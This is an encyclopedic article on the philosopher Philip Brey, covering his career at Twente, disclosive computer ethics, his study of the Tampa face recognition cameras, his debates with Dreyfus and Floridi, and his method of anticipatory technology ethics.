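# Philip Brey, philosopher and ethicist of technology at the University of Twente

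## Education, university posts and leadership

Philip Brey (born 1966) is professor of philosophy and ethics of technology at the University of Twente, a technical university in the east of the Netherlands. Philosophy of technology studies what technology is and how it affects people, society and values. Brey mainly writes procedures that engineers, funders and ethics committees can follow to find the moral problems in a technology, if possible before it reaches the market. People outside philosophy are most likely to come across his name through the European Union, whose ethics review of research proposals uses an approach to AI that he developed with Brandt Dainow. Within the field, he has also been president of two international societies and leads a ten-year Dutch research programme with a budget of €27 million.

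Much of the information about Brey's career comes from Brey himself, in staff profiles, a lecture and a short history of his field. Other institutions confirm much about his posts and grants, but the account of who first had which idea is harder to check.

### From San Diego to Twente

Brey studied philosophy at Radboud University in Nijmegen and at the University of California, Berkeley, and received his doctorate from the University of California, San Diego, in 1995. The 4TU.Ethics profile *Philip Brey* lists his dissertation as *The Role of Cognitive Science in Epistemology and the Philosophy of Science*. His supervisor was Paul Churchland, a philosopher best known for the view that brain science will overturn much of our everyday picture of the mind. Judging by its title, the dissertation was about knowledge and the science of the mind, not technology.

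Brey began working on technology in his first job, as an assistant professor at Delft University of Technology, where the philosophy department then had three members. In 1996 he moved to Twente, where he has stayed. In *Recent Developments in Dutch and European Philosophy and Ethics of Technology* (2020), he recalls that the department's research programme had just had a poor evaluation, that its staff were in their late fifties and sixties, and that he was its first new member in a long time. Its head, Hans Achterhuis, was looking for ideas. When Achterhuis retired in 2007, Brey succeeded him as full professor, from 1 October, and as department chairman. Peter-Paul Verbeek, who studies how devices shape their users' perception and conduct, became a second full professor a couple of years later.

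### The empirical turn

The years at Delft and the first years at Twente coincided with what Dutch philosophers call the empirical turn, a change in how they wrote about technology. For most of the twentieth century, leading philosophers of technology such as Martin Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and Herbert Marcuse had criticized modern technology as a whole. By the 1980s many of their successors had lost patience with this tradition. *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn* (Brey, 2010) sums up their complaints that the older authors saw mostly harm, described technology as a force that develops by its own logic whatever people choose, and wrote about "Technology-with-a-capital-T" but hardly ever about a particular machine. Treating technology as a single, unstoppable force left them with little advice on how to improve it.

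Brey's history of the Dutch side begins with Peter Kroes, who arrived at Delft as full professor in 1995, while Brey was there. Kroes asked how anyone could understand the consequences of technology without understanding technology itself. He proposed a research programme on engineering, especially design, that would draw on detailed knowledge of what engineers do. At Twente, Achterhuis also called for an empirical turn, but he kept the focus on technology's consequences. His group would study how specific technologies and practices affect people, society and the environment. It drew on ethics, political philosophy and philosophical anthropology, while Delft drew on the philosophy of science. Eindhoven, the third technical university, took an approach similar to Delft's under Anthonie Meijers. Administrative pressure also encouraged these developments, because in the mid-1990s Dutch universities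 had to give their research programmes a well-defined focus. The three departments independently chose technology.

Brey claims a modest part in the Twente version. In a footnote to the 2020 history, he recalls that Achterhuis asked for his ideas about the new programme, that he said the field should become more empirically informed, and that Achterhuis later credited him as one of its inspirations. This is his own recollection of a private conversation more than twenty years earlier, but his publications do place him close to the events. He wrote the chapter on Hubert Dreyfus, the American critic of AI, in Achterhuis's edited book on American philosophers of technology, which appeared in Dutch in 1997 and in English in 2001 with "the empirical turn" in its English title. He also co-wrote a chapter on engineering design in the volume with which Kroes and Meijers launched the Delft programme,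 and is probably one of the few people who wrote for both books.

The 2010 article treats the two programmes as separate empirical turns, one oriented to society and the other to engineering. Both favour concrete cases and put description before judgement. Brey worried that they would drift apart, since some textbooks and anthologies already covered one and ignored the other. He thought they needed each other, because an account of how engineers assign a function to an artifact helps explain how its users come to depend on it, and an account of the users' world improves the description of design.

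### The inaugural lecture of 2008

Brey set out his programme in his inaugural lecture, *Technology and Everything of Value*, on 9 October 2008. Brey (2008) starts from five social problems: environmental damage, resource scarcity, threats to public safety, weakening social cohesion, and rising health care costs. Technology contributes to each problem and may also help solve it. It does harm through side effects, such as greenhouse gas emissions from combustion engines, and through misuse or overuse. It helps by removing a physical cause, as carbon capture does, or by changing behaviour, as a meter that shows drivers their emissions might. Whether the harm or the help is greater depends on how people choose to develop and use a technology.

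Brey argued that those choices go wrong because the people who understand technology and the people who understand society lack a common language. Engineers often know little about social processes, and social scientists often know little about engineering, so large projects fail because of social facts that nobody foresaw. Philosophers can help by connecting matters that different disciplines study separately, clarifying terms that everyone uses but few define, such as "sustainable", and saying what would be good, where most sciences only describe what is. Brey began by claiming that only philosophy of technology can show how the various sides of such problems are connected. He then named technology assessment and several other fields that work on the same gap, so his case that philosophers contribute something useful is stronger than his case that only they can do it.

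The lecture's most distinctive argument is that applied ethics overlooks things that are valuable but are not moral values in the usual sense. Brey's example was online shopping. If people buy on the internet, they visit city centres less, and the city's social cohesion may suffer. Brey argued that an applied ethicist would find no violated moral principle and declare the development neutral, overlooking the value of social cohesion. He wanted evaluations that also count cultural, social, political, economic, ecological and personal value, hence the lecture's title. He anticipated the objection that ethics in its broad sense already covers all kinds of goodness, and answered that applied ethicists in practice confine themselves to preventing injury and respecting other people.

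The hard part is weighing such values against each other. Brey proposed asking which of them matters more for people's good lives, because he thought philosophers generally accept well-being as the ultimate value. That overstates the agreement, since pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin denied that all values can be measured by a single standard. Brey himself granted that people differ over what a good life is. He said that philosophers should consider the different conceptions and also criticise them, but he gave no procedure for doing so. The 2010 article leaves open how to compare safety with privacy, or a strong economy with a clean environment.

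Brey's second complaint in the lecture was that ethicists of technology wrote about existing products or the general duties of engineers, and had no good models for anticipating the moral issues of a technology still in development. This complaint influenced his later work more than the first. He repeated it in 2010 and added that the empirical turn had not produced a single monograph on the theory and methods of technology ethics in general.

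### Reflective and constructive philosophy of technology

By the mid-2010s Brey was calling the kind of work he wanted "constructive" philosophy of technology. In this work, philosophers do research and intervene alongside engineers, firms, policy makers and others to improve technologies and technology policy. He distinguished it from "reflective" philosophy of technology, which is scholarship that tries to understand what technology is and what it does to society and human life. Both terms appear in the title of an article he published in Chinese in 2014. In the 2020 history he presents the move from reflective to constructive work as a "societal turn", the field's third after the empirical turn and a turn towards ethics.

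In 2020 Brey was one of six authors of an ethical analysis of the Dutch COVID-19 notification app. The University of Twente's *Prof.Dr. Philip Brey* describes a project with a supermarket company that wanted to use big data and AI to improve its staff's well-being, a good intention that carried an evident risk to their privacy. The profile also mentions a pilot course in data ethics for the insurer Achmea and the Dutch tax authority.

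Brey estimates that ethics often makes up as much as 80 per cent of the research in the Dutch departments, and he attributes the change partly to the funding available for it in the Netherlands and from the European Union. The EU scheme, "responsible research and innovation", followed a Dutch programme that the national research council NWO had designed with Brey's colleagues, so the philosophers had helped to create the demand for their own research. Brey counts this as a success, and it is one, but he does not address the concern that scholars who depend on such schemes may become slow to ask whether a technology should exist at all.

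### Two societies and a national centre

Brey was president of the Society for Philosophy and Technology (SPT), the international association of scholars in the field, from 2009 to 2011. In his 2011 presidential address, he introduced the method he calls anticipatory technology ethics.

He has also been president of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT), which brings together scholars of computer and information ethics. His profiles don't list the years, but a biography at the Social Trends Institute describes him as president of INSEIT and scientific director of the Dutch ethics centre at the same time. He was scientific director from 2013 to 2017, so his presidency must have fallen at least partly in that period. In 2022 INSEIT gave him its Weizenbaum Award for excellence in digital ethics, according to 4TU.Ethics. The award is named after Joseph Weizenbaum,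 the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and became a critic of his own discipline.

When the technical universities of Delft, Eindhoven and Twente formed a federation in 2007, it invited proposals for joint centres of excellence. Brey founded one of these, the Dutch centre 3TU.Ethics, with Kroes, Meijers and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft. It coordinates research on the ethics of technology across the universities and has had a joint doctoral programme since 2008. Van den Hoven was the first director. Brey was the second, from 2013 to 2017 according to his University of Twente staff profile, and Meijers followed, according to TU Eindhoven's *Anthonie Meijers*. The centre became 4TU.Ethics after Wageningen University joined the federation, around 2018, though the only source for that year is Brey's recollection. By 2019 he counted more than seventy researchers in the centre.

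### The Vici project and ESDiT

Brey's first large grant was a Vici, which NWO awards to outstanding individual researchers. The €1.25 million grant funded research on new media and the quality of life from 2006 to 2012. Six researchers, including Brey, studied questions such as whether virtual friendships can be as good as others and how mobile phones improve or worsen people's lives. By Brey's count, the project produced more than 100 peer-reviewed publications. *Virtual worlds and personal well being*, a notice from the Dutch engineers' association KIVI, confirms that he coordinated the work but calls the grant a Vidi, which is a smaller award in the same series. Two European projects on research ethics and new technology, SATORI and SIENNA, came later.

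The largest project is Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), which runs from 2020 to 2029. Gravitation, a Dutch scheme for long-term basic research, funds it. The journalist Merel Postma reported that the 2019 round gave €114 million to six projects. ESDiT received €17.9 million of this, according to Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges* (2019), and matching funds from the participating institutions bring its total to €27 million. TU Delft's *TPM participates in new Gravitation programme* describes ESDiT as the first project on ethics and technology that the scheme had supported.

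Sources differ on how many universities take part. Twente's page on Brey lists six: Twente, Delft, Utrecht, Eindhoven, Wageningen and Leiden. His staff profile gives seven. The seventh is probably University Medical Center Utrecht, which Leiden University's announcement lists as a separate partner.

The idea behind ESDiT goes beyond the empirical turn. At the time of the award, Brey explained in the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges* that technology alters the basic concepts and values philosophers use to judge it, so they have to update these before using them to study technology. He has pointed to brain-computer interfaces and nanomedicine as signs that people are redesigning the human body and mind. If that is right, an ethicist cannot simply take a settled notion of the human being and ask whether a device respects it.

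The programme's most accessible product so far is van de Poel, Frank and colleagues' *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (2023), an open-access introduction. In its opening chapter, van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues, including Brey, distinguish technologies that merely have large effects from those that challenge existing institutions and social practices. Brey also co-wrote the chapter on conceptual disruption and is preparing a practical manual for revising concepts that technology has unsettled. The staff has grown from about sixty researchers to more than a hundred, according to AcademicTransfer's *Research Programme Manager*, a 2024 job advertisement. Wageningen University's *NWO Gravitation program on Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDIT)* describes a group there that works on the philosophy of synthetic biology and of biomimicry, design that imitates nature.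 4TU.Ethics' *International conference on Technology Ethics in Turbulent Times* announced a joint conference with ESDiT at Wageningen for 4 to 6 November 2026. No mid-term review of the programme appears to be public, so outsiders have little beyond its own publications to judge it by.

Brey very probably still leads it. The 4TU.Ethics profile, which is recent enough to include an article from 2026, lists him as programme leader. The short biography in Gertz (2026), *University of Twente Philosophy Lecture*, omits the role, but it also omits his other offices. That notice announced a talk by Brey for April 2026 on how to assess technologies that disrupt the structures people live by. He distinguishes institutional, relational, moral-normative, epistemic and conceptual disruption, and argues that each raises ethical questions that an inventory of harms to individuals and groups would miss.

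## Exposing the values built into computer systems

In 2000, Brey published the first of his three main methods, disclosive computer ethics, which is a way of exposing values built into computer systems that nobody has yet noticed or disputed. *Disclosive Computer Ethics* (Brey, 2000) begins by criticizing how computer ethicists chose their subjects. They typically took a practice that people were already arguing about, such as software theft, hacking or internet pornography, described it, and then applied moral principles to it. This approach misses practices whose moral problems have gone unnoticed. Ethicists who follow it also judge what people do with computers without examining the computers themselves.

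One of Brey's examples was the search engine, which most users at the time saw as neutral. Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum had argued that search algorithms were often discriminatory, and so threatened the idea that everyone has an equal chance of being heard on the Web. This could happen without anyone misusing a search engine. Brey called such practices morally opaque, and he acknowledged that Introna, Nissenbaum, Batya Friedman and others were already studying them. He gave this research a name, argued for doing more of it, and proposed a procedure for carrying it out.

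### The procedure

The analyst looks for "embedded normativity", meaning moral values and norms that a system's design supports or undermines. The analyst starts with one technology and one value, and defines the value only loosely, in its everyday sense. A companion paper, *Method in Computer Ethics* (Brey, 2000), gives the example of an electronic credit-rating system. The analyst would start from a common-sense idea of fairness and check whether the system treats any group unfairly by that standard.

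Moral theory comes in later, for two reasons. Someone who rejects a particular theory of privacy will also reject findings that depend on it, but might have accepted the same findings if they were stated in plain terms. Theoretical vocabulary can also bias the description of the system before anyone has examined it properly.

Brey proposed starting from four values that almost everyone accepts, however differently they interpret them.

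| Value | Loose definition | What the analyst looks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice | Nobody gains or loses unfairly | Groups that lose power, opportunities or income without good reason |
| Autonomy | People set their own goals and act on them | Constraints on users, or dependence on the system and its operators |
| Democracy | Every member can influence political decisions | Shifts in political power, especially in control over information |
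| Privacy | People control their exposure to others | Observation, interference and loss of control over personal data |

The research has three levels. At the disclosure level, philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists ideally examine the system together, because its effects depend on both the code and the institutions around it. At the theoretical level, philosophers develop moral theory where existing theory falls short, as Brey thought it did for privacy. At the application level, someone with philosophical skills and solid knowledge of the technical, legal and social facts applies the theory to the findings and reaches a judgement. Ordinary computer ethics needs only the last two levels. An ethicist who writes about anonymous speech online, for instance, usually knows from the start what the practice is and why it raises moral questions.

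### Face recognition in Tampa

The parts of Brey's study of police cameras in Florida fit the three levels fairly well, though the study does not use their names. *Ethical Aspects of Facial Recognition Systems in Public Places* (Brey, 2004) examines FaceIt, a program that the Tampa police connected to 36 cameras in the Ybor City entertainment district in June 2001. FaceIt analysed up to eighty points on a face and encoded them in a "faceprint" as small as 88 bytes. It then searched a database of about 30,000 images of wanted felons, past sexual offenders, missing children and runaways. The computer rated each resemblance from 1 to 10 and sounded an alarm at 8.5 or above. An officer at the screens would then alert colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and checked their identity.

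The public debate pitted security against privacy and freedom. The American Civil Liberties Union compared the system to a digital line-up of the whole public, and other critics feared that false matches would get innocent people arrested. In the system's defense, a city councilman said the software was no different from a policeman walking around with a mug shot, and a law professor said nobody can reasonably expect privacy in a public place. The police pointed out that the system immediately discarded faces that matched nobody. The manufacturer accepted that privacy could suffer, but thought that warning signs and limits on the database would keep the harm small.

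So the case was hardly opaque by the time Brey wrote about it. At the disclosure level, he mainly added an analysis of "function creep", a term he took from a RAND report that favoured the technology. The police could add new groups to the database, such as political activists, or use the cameras for new purposes, such as predicting crime. Intelligence agencies or companies could ask for access, and the system could spread to other kinds of places. The software was flexible enough to make all of this easy, and no specific law prevented it.

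Brey drew on Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. People reveal information in a particular setting, and that setting has norms about where the information may go next. Someone who shows their face in the street has not agreed to take part in a police line-up. The system may therefore violate privacy even if the police never misuse it and even if the scanned faces are discarded. Brey added that biometric technology turns part of a person's body into a file that other people control and that the person cannot read, which many find dehumanizing.

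Brey did not treat privacy as absolute, because security protects basic rights too. He held that critics would have to show that the loss of privacy outweighed the gain in security. In Tampa, the system brought no security gain. The police suspended it in August 2003, after two years without a single arrest or positive identification. A trial at Palm Beach airport had produced 1,081 false alarms in four weeks, and had stopped people who were in the database only 47 per cent of the time. Brey concluded that the use of such systems in public places still faced major problems, and that nobody could justify the loss of privacy by citing security that the technology did not deliver.

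This conclusion depends heavily on the system's inaccuracy, which engineers could fix. If the system were accurate, the security argument would apply again, and Brey's study does not settle how much privacy it would justify giving up.

Brey's analysis also has a gap at the disclosure level. He took most of his technical information from the manufacturer's websites and repeated the claim that faceprints are resistant to differences in skin tone. He discussed error as if everyone ran the same risk of a false match. Lucas Introna and David Wood examined the algorithms in *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance* (2004) and argued that they do not treat all faces equally. That is a question of justice, the first value on Brey's own list. His method recommends having a computer scientist on the team, who might have caught the problem.

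### Are the values in the machine or in its use?

Disclosive ethics makes sense only if a machine can promote some values over others. Many people think it cannot, a view Brey calls the neutrality thesis. A hammer, for example, can drive nails, flatten dough, hold down paper or kill someone, and these uses seem to have no consequence in common. On this view, ethicists should study what people do with artifacts rather than the artifacts themselves.

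In the handbook chapter *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, printed in 2010, Brey (2009) replies that the thesis sets too strict a standard, since a consequence can be built into an artifact without following from every use. People can use a petrol car as a museum piece, a barricade or a shelter from the rain, but these uses are peripheral. The central uses, which explain why manufacturers keep making cars, all involve driving, which burns fuel, makes noise and pollutes the air. Brey describes these consequences as strong tendencies because a driver could fit a device that captures the exhaust gases.

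An embedded value is a kind of built-in consequence, a tendency to promote or harm the realization of a value across an artifact's central uses. Spyware harms privacy in all its typical uses, so harm to privacy is one of its embedded "disvalues". Norms can be embedded too, as when a browser that blocks cookies enforces the rule that websites should not collect information about their visitors.

A defender of neutrality could answer that "central use" is a fact about people. If everyone began using cars as barricades, the built-in pollution would disappear although the cars had not changed, which would show that the value lay in the use. Brey partly concedes this when he says that built-in consequences are always relative to typical uses and contexts. His version of an embedded value is a relation between an artifact and a settled way of using it. That is weaker than the word "embedded" suggests,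 but enough for his purpose, because a designer can usually find out what the settled use will be and change the design. As Brey also says, the argument works best for machines that act on their own or stay in a fixed setting, and worst for hand tools.

Designers can build values into a computer system without intending to. Brey extends Friedman and Nissenbaum's classification of bias to values in general. Some values come from the designers or their society. Others come from technical limits, as when a small screen gives an advantage to whatever the program lists first. Still others emerge only when the setting changes, as when a bank puts a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where few people can read.

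Another dispute concerns the list of four values. Introna objected in 2005 that an analyst should reveal hidden politics and interests without deciding beforehand which values ought to prevail. *Disclosive computer ethics?*, a published reply to Brey, argues more bluntly that the method simply moves attention to the issues Brey considers important. Brey answers that findings about widely shared values are more likely to win acceptance and improve policy. That is a reason to report findings in terms of those values, but it doesn't show that analysts looking for the four values will notice others. However, Brey said from the start that the list was open, and he later suggested adding trust, community, dignity and accountability.

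### Thinking machines, information objects and moral agents

Brey also wrote about whether machines can think, whether people owe anything to inanimate things, and whether artifacts can be moral agents. The earliest of these pieces is his 1997 chapter on Hubert Dreyfus for Achterhuis's book. The English version, *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), sets out Dreyfus's case against "symbolic" AI, which tries to produce intelligence by having computers manipulate symbols according to formal rules. A program that reads the word "hot" needs a rule to decide between "high in temperature" and "spicy" based on context, such as whether the text is about food. But a text about spicy food may also mention a hot plate, so the program needs another rule for applying the first one, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they have bodies and grow up in a world that already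 makes sense to them as a whole.

Brey accepted the regress argument but had doubts about Dreyfus's claim about the body. He thought the claim was probably wrong if it meant that all intelligence is spread through the body, since people who are paralysed or lose limbs can still reason abstractly. It was more plausible if it meant that intelligence can develop only with the help of a body, because children's first words and numbers are closely tied to things they see and handle. Dreyfus also held that computers could be competent at a task but never expert, and Brey asked who decides which of the two a task requires, which Dreyfus had not asked. A legislature could tell judges to sentence by a fixed list of criteria, and a computer could then do the job. Whether it should depends on whether the legislature was right to remove the judges' intuition.

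AI researchers disputed Dreyfus's critique early on. In 1968, Seymour Papert of MIT replied with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. Brey considered two later challenges. The CYC project had tried to write down common sense in more than a million assertions, but it had not solved language understanding. The chess computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Brey thought chess was unusually easy to turn into a finite search problem. He judged that Dreyfus had been right in many respects, and noted that no program could yet answer open-ended questions about a text, interpret images or solve creative problems.

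Programs now do all three. They are neural networks, which learn from examples, so their success does not refute Dreyfus's argument against hand-written rules. It does refute, at least for language and mathematics, his further prediction that a network would need a humanlike body and upbringing to generalize as people do. Brey's doubts about embodiment have held up better on this point than Dreyfus's pessimism.

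In 2008 Brey challenged a moral theory that Luciano Floridi had proposed as the foundation of computer ethics. Floridi argued in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* that a thing needs only to be an information object to deserve some moral respect, and that everything qualifies because one can describe anything as a bundle of data and procedures. He reasoned that the test cannot be rationality, since people respect humans who lack it. People also respect animals, some rocks and some works of art, and according to Floridi, what all these have in common is that they are information objects.

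In *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, Brey (2008) agreed that some inanimate things deserve respect but rejected the conclusion that all information objects have intrinsic value. He argued that a thing can deserve respect without having value in itself, as when people respect a neighbour's belongings for the neighbour's sake. Even if rocks and paintings did have intrinsic value, they might have it for different reasons, so it would not follow that everything else has it too. Brey added that this view gives a human being and a vat of toxic waste equal worth as information objects. He also doubted that information exists independently of observers, as intrinsic value would require. For example, a person can learn a tree's age from its rings only if they have the concepts of a tree and of time.

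Floridi could reply that this respect is minimal and that people have further worth which overrides it. Brey expected this answer and said that the further worth must then come from some other theory, which would provide most of the moral guidance. He suggested basing the theory on respect, so that objects would matter because of their value to people or animals. This version is easier to defend, but it gives up Floridi's distinctive claim that things count for their own sake.

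By 2014 several philosophers had gone further and described artifacts as moral agents. For Bruno Latour, a speed bump enforces a moral rule much as a police officer does. Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson argued that the bump even has a kind of intention, because its designer directed it at cars. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) began with the usual philosophical concept of a moral agent as something that can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, and that other people expect to behave morally and hold responsible. A speed bump meets none of these conditions. But Brey allowed that people may revise a concept if the new version is more useful. His test was whether the revision brings out something important without hiding something else. Calling artifacts agents brings out their influence on conduct but hides how they differ from people.

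As an alternative, he proposed "structural ethics", which studies whole arrangements of people, organizations, animals and things. Any component with moral implications is a "moral factor". The speed bump and the driver are both factors, but only the driver is also an agent.

Latour would object that the driver does not act alone either. A person buckles up because of the car's warning light, the engineers and the police, so singling out the human is just a choice of emphasis. Powers and Johnson could say that their view does not hide human responsibility, because they already hold the designers responsible for the speed bump. Brey's distinction is still clearer when someone has to be blamed, because a speed bump cannot be punished. Robots are a harder case, because Brey allowed that some future machines might be capable of moral deliberation, though he expected them to lack other features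 of full moral agents.

### Virtual worlds and well-being

Brey has written about virtual reality for longer than about almost any other technology. *The Ethics of Representation and Action in Virtual Reality* (1999) covers two subjects, according to its abstract on the PhilPeople index. The first is what a system lets its users do, including whether acts that are immoral outside a simulation are also immoral inside one, and whether designers may model them. The second is misrepresentation and bias in how a system depicts reality. Brey's definition of embedded values suits the first subject better. In the 2010 chapter, he accepted that a game may express racial prejudice, but left open how often such content leads players to adopt that prejudice.

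Brey later turned to the question of what kind of reality virtual things have. He published a paper on it in 2003, in a journal issue on John Searle's theory of social reality, and another in 2014, on the physical and social reality of virtual worlds. *The Metaverse: A Critical Assessment* followed in 2025, along with an article on augmented reality written with two colleagues. 4TU.Ethics also lists forthcoming chapters on metaverse ethics and on AI in virtual worlds. His work on the metaverse differs from his earlier work mainly in scale. In 1999 he asked what a designer should put into a simulation and what a user may do there, while the metaverse is a proposal for connected virtual worlds in which people would work, shop and meet. By 2025 he had also developed anticipatory ethics, a method for judging technologies that are still largely plans.

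In his writings on well-being, Brey asks whether a system improves people's lives, a broader question than whether it violates privacy or fairness. He raised this question in a 1998 article on new media and the quality of life, and the Vici grant later paid for a group to pursue it. *The Good Life in a Technological Age* (2012), which he edited with Adam Briggle and Edward Spence, combines empirical research on technology's psychological, social and political effects with philosophical work on what a good life is. Brey's own chapter covers well-being in philosophy, psychology and economics. A second collection, *Well-Being in Contemporary Society* (2015), also covers globalization and consumerism. In a handbook chapter the same year, he discussed how to design for well-being.

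## Anticipating the ethics of technologies that do not yet exist

Disclosive computer ethics studies computer systems that already exist. Ethicists have much less to examine when a technology is still in the laboratory, because nobody knows which products will come out of it, how people will use them or what the consequences will be. Brey calls this the problem of uncertainty. If ethicists wait until the consequences are visible, companies may already have spent billions on one way of building the technology, and changing it is hard.

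Brey proposes anticipatory technology ethics (ATE), a method for forecasting a technology's products and uses and then judging them ethically. He presented it in his presidential address to the Society for Philosophy and Technology in Denton, Texas, on 27 May 2011, and published it in the journal *NanoEthics* as *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012). A companion paper, *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (2012), applies it to information technology.

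Brey sees two ways of dealing with the uncertainty. The generic approach considers only features that nearly all products of a technology will share. People knew early on, for example, that nuclear energy would produce radioactive waste whatever the design of the reactor. The forecasting approach predicts particular devices and uses, such as nanoparticles that deliver a drug to one part of the body, and looks for the moral problems these would bring. Forecasting finds many more problems than the generic approach but is less reliable, because some of its predictions will be wrong. Brey prefers forecasting to the extent that forecasts can be reliable, but he does not show in the 2012 papers that they can be.

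Brey found shortcomings in three existing forecasting methods. Ethical technology assessment, which Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2006, was vague about what to learn from engineers and how to analyse it, and its nine-item checklist left out autonomy, dignity and informed consent. The techno-ethical scenarios of Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding predicted which moral controversies would arise and how people would settle them, but did not address how they should be settled. The scenarios could therefore miss the hidden problems that disclosive ethics was meant to expose. ETICA, an EU-funded method for information technology, was the most elaborate of the three, but it took many of its predictions from texts that used no forecasting method, and it mostly discussed generic issues.

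Brey borrowed from all three, most of all from ETICA. He considered it a strength of the scenarios that they allow for moral change, but he did not adopt this feature. People in 2040 may care less about privacy than people do now, or understand responsibility differently. ATE has no step for such changes, and its users judge future products by present values.

### Three levels, six stages

An ATE study examines a technology at three levels, with different sources of information.

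| Level | What the analyst examines | Whom or what to consult | Example of an issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | The techniques that define the field | Engineers | Genetic engineering alters DNA |
| Artifact | Devices and procedures that may come out of the field | Existing forecasts, then panels of engineers, forecasters, historians, sociologists and marketing experts | Smartphones can reveal their users' location |
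| Application | A particular use, by particular people, in a particular setting | The same as for artifacts | Doctors use IVF to help older women conceive |

At the technology and artifact levels, the analyst looks for features that are controversial in themselves, consequences that follow from almost any use, and serious risks, such as nuclear research leading to a bomb. The consequences that follow from almost any use are much the same as the built-in consequences in Brey's earlier work. At the application level, the analyst considers the purpose of the use, its side effects on users, and its effects on other people, such as those who live near a factory that emits toxic fumes. General issues are not always the most important. Brey thinks nuclear weapons and nuclear power, for example, raise weightier questions than nuclear technology as such.

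The first stage is foresight. The analyst asks how the new techniques might combine with others, as when engineered nanomaterials and tissue engineering together yield new kinds of tissue. The analyst then asks which fields could use the results and whether enough people would want them. Company plans and even science fiction can supply ideas, if experts check that they are feasible. Ethicists may also have to make their own forecasts, because ordinary forecasters have little reason to ask how someone might abuse a brain implant.

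In the identification stage, the analyst turns each value into observable conditions and checks the forecast against them. Brey's example is information privacy, which he describes as the right to control access to one's personal information. The condition is that people can actually control that access. If they probably won't be able to do so with a forecast system, the analyst records a privacy issue.

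A checklist supplies the values, in four groups:

- **Harms and risks:** damage to health, to human capabilities, to the environment and to society.
- **Rights:** freedom, autonomy, dignity, privacy, property and other human rights, as well as animal rights and welfare.
- **Justice:** fair distribution of goods and risks, including between generations and between North and South, and equal treatment.
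- **Well-being and the common good:** support for happiness, friendship and knowledge, and for democracy, culture and vital institutions.

This checklist is much longer than the list of four values in disclosive computer ethics, but Brey says no checklist can be complete. Most would miss the question of whether advanced robots should have rights, for instance, because it hardly arises for other technologies. He therefore tells analysts to search the literature as well, and to work from the bottom up, using the values of the people affected or the analysts' own moral intuitions. He gives no procedure for the bottom-up work, although analysts would have to rely on it to find issues that nobody has written about yet.

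In the evaluation stage that follows, the analyst judges how serious each issue is, how likely it is to matter in society and which other values it conflicts with. ATE has no rule for settling such conflicts, a difficulty that Brey had also left open in his inaugural lecture. Three optional stages then apply the results. Design feedback changes the product, responsibility assignment divides the moral duties among those involved, and governance produces advice for policy makers.

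### A home that profiles the people in it

Brey's main example is ambient intelligence, surroundings with built-in sensors and computers that detect people and respond to their behaviour and presumed wishes. He sketches each stage for this example but completes none of them.

For the technology level, Brey uses Marc Langheinrich's 2001 analysis of four features that affect privacy: the systems are everywhere, they are invisible, they sense what happens around them, and they extend memory. A system may register who is in a room and what they do and say, often without their knowledge. For the artifact level, Brey takes predicted devices from existing studies, including interactive bathroom mirrors, fridges that buy food automatically and stereos that choose music to suit the mood in the room. A device that infers emotions or desires raises a privacy issue in any setting. Other issues appear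 only at the application level. For example, such a device might ask its users to consent to its decisions, but young children cannot give informed consent.

Brey's definition of privacy applies easily to this case, though he does not apply it step by step. People cannot control access to information if they do not know that a device is collecting it. A home that builds a profile of its occupants' behaviour without their knowledge therefore does not protect their privacy under this definition. It might if it showed them the profile and let them erase it.

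For the evaluation, Brey asks how serious the loss of privacy is, what the arguments are for and against permitting it, and how privacy conflicts with autonomy, security and well-being. He does not answer these questions, so the following details are invented. Suppose the occupant is an 80-year-old woman who lives alone, and the system calls for help if she does not get up in the morning. The profile makes her safer and may let her stay in her own home longer. It would also let an insurer see that she sleeps badly and seldom goes out. An analyst might conclude that she may reasonably accept profiling for emergencies, but that nobody should use the data for anything else.

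For design feedback, Brey suggests limiting the storage and transmission of personal data, encrypting it and asking for consent. In the invented case, the system could do all its analysis inside the house and send out only the alarm. Brey makes designers responsible for safeguarding privacy and users responsible for being aware of threats to it. The users' duty is hard to reconcile with his own analysis, because people can hardly watch for threats from a system designed to be invisible. On governance, he says only that the analyst would recommend rules on design and use. One example, which like the invented case is not Brey's, would be a rule forbidding insurers to buy household profiles.

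### The charge of speculation

Five years before Brey's paper, the same journal published an attack on this kind of ethics, *If and Then* (2007), by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann of Darmstadt. Nordmann described arguments that begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that demands attention now, and in which a remote possibility comes to be treated as certain. Some people argued, for example, that if science can extend life indefinitely, opposing the research is tantamount to murder. That conclusion follows only if the research will succeed, which nobody had shown.

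Nordmann's practical objection was that ethical concern is a scarce resource. Ethicists who devote it to immortality or mind-reading machines have less for technologies that are already changing people's lives. His main target was the debate about human enhancement, but he thought other debates about nanotechnology, biotechnology and the brain had the same problem. He said ethicists could instead study what already exists at an early stage, such as researchers' promises and funders' responses to them, or wait for a definite problem, as they did with the toxicity of nanoparticles.

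Nordmann thanked Brey in a footnote for pointing out a related argument, but neither of Brey's 2012 papers cites Nordmann. The papers mention the danger of idle speculation but argue that silence would be worse, because ethicists could then comment only when it was too late to change much. This is a good reason to try forecasting, but it does not show that forecasting works.

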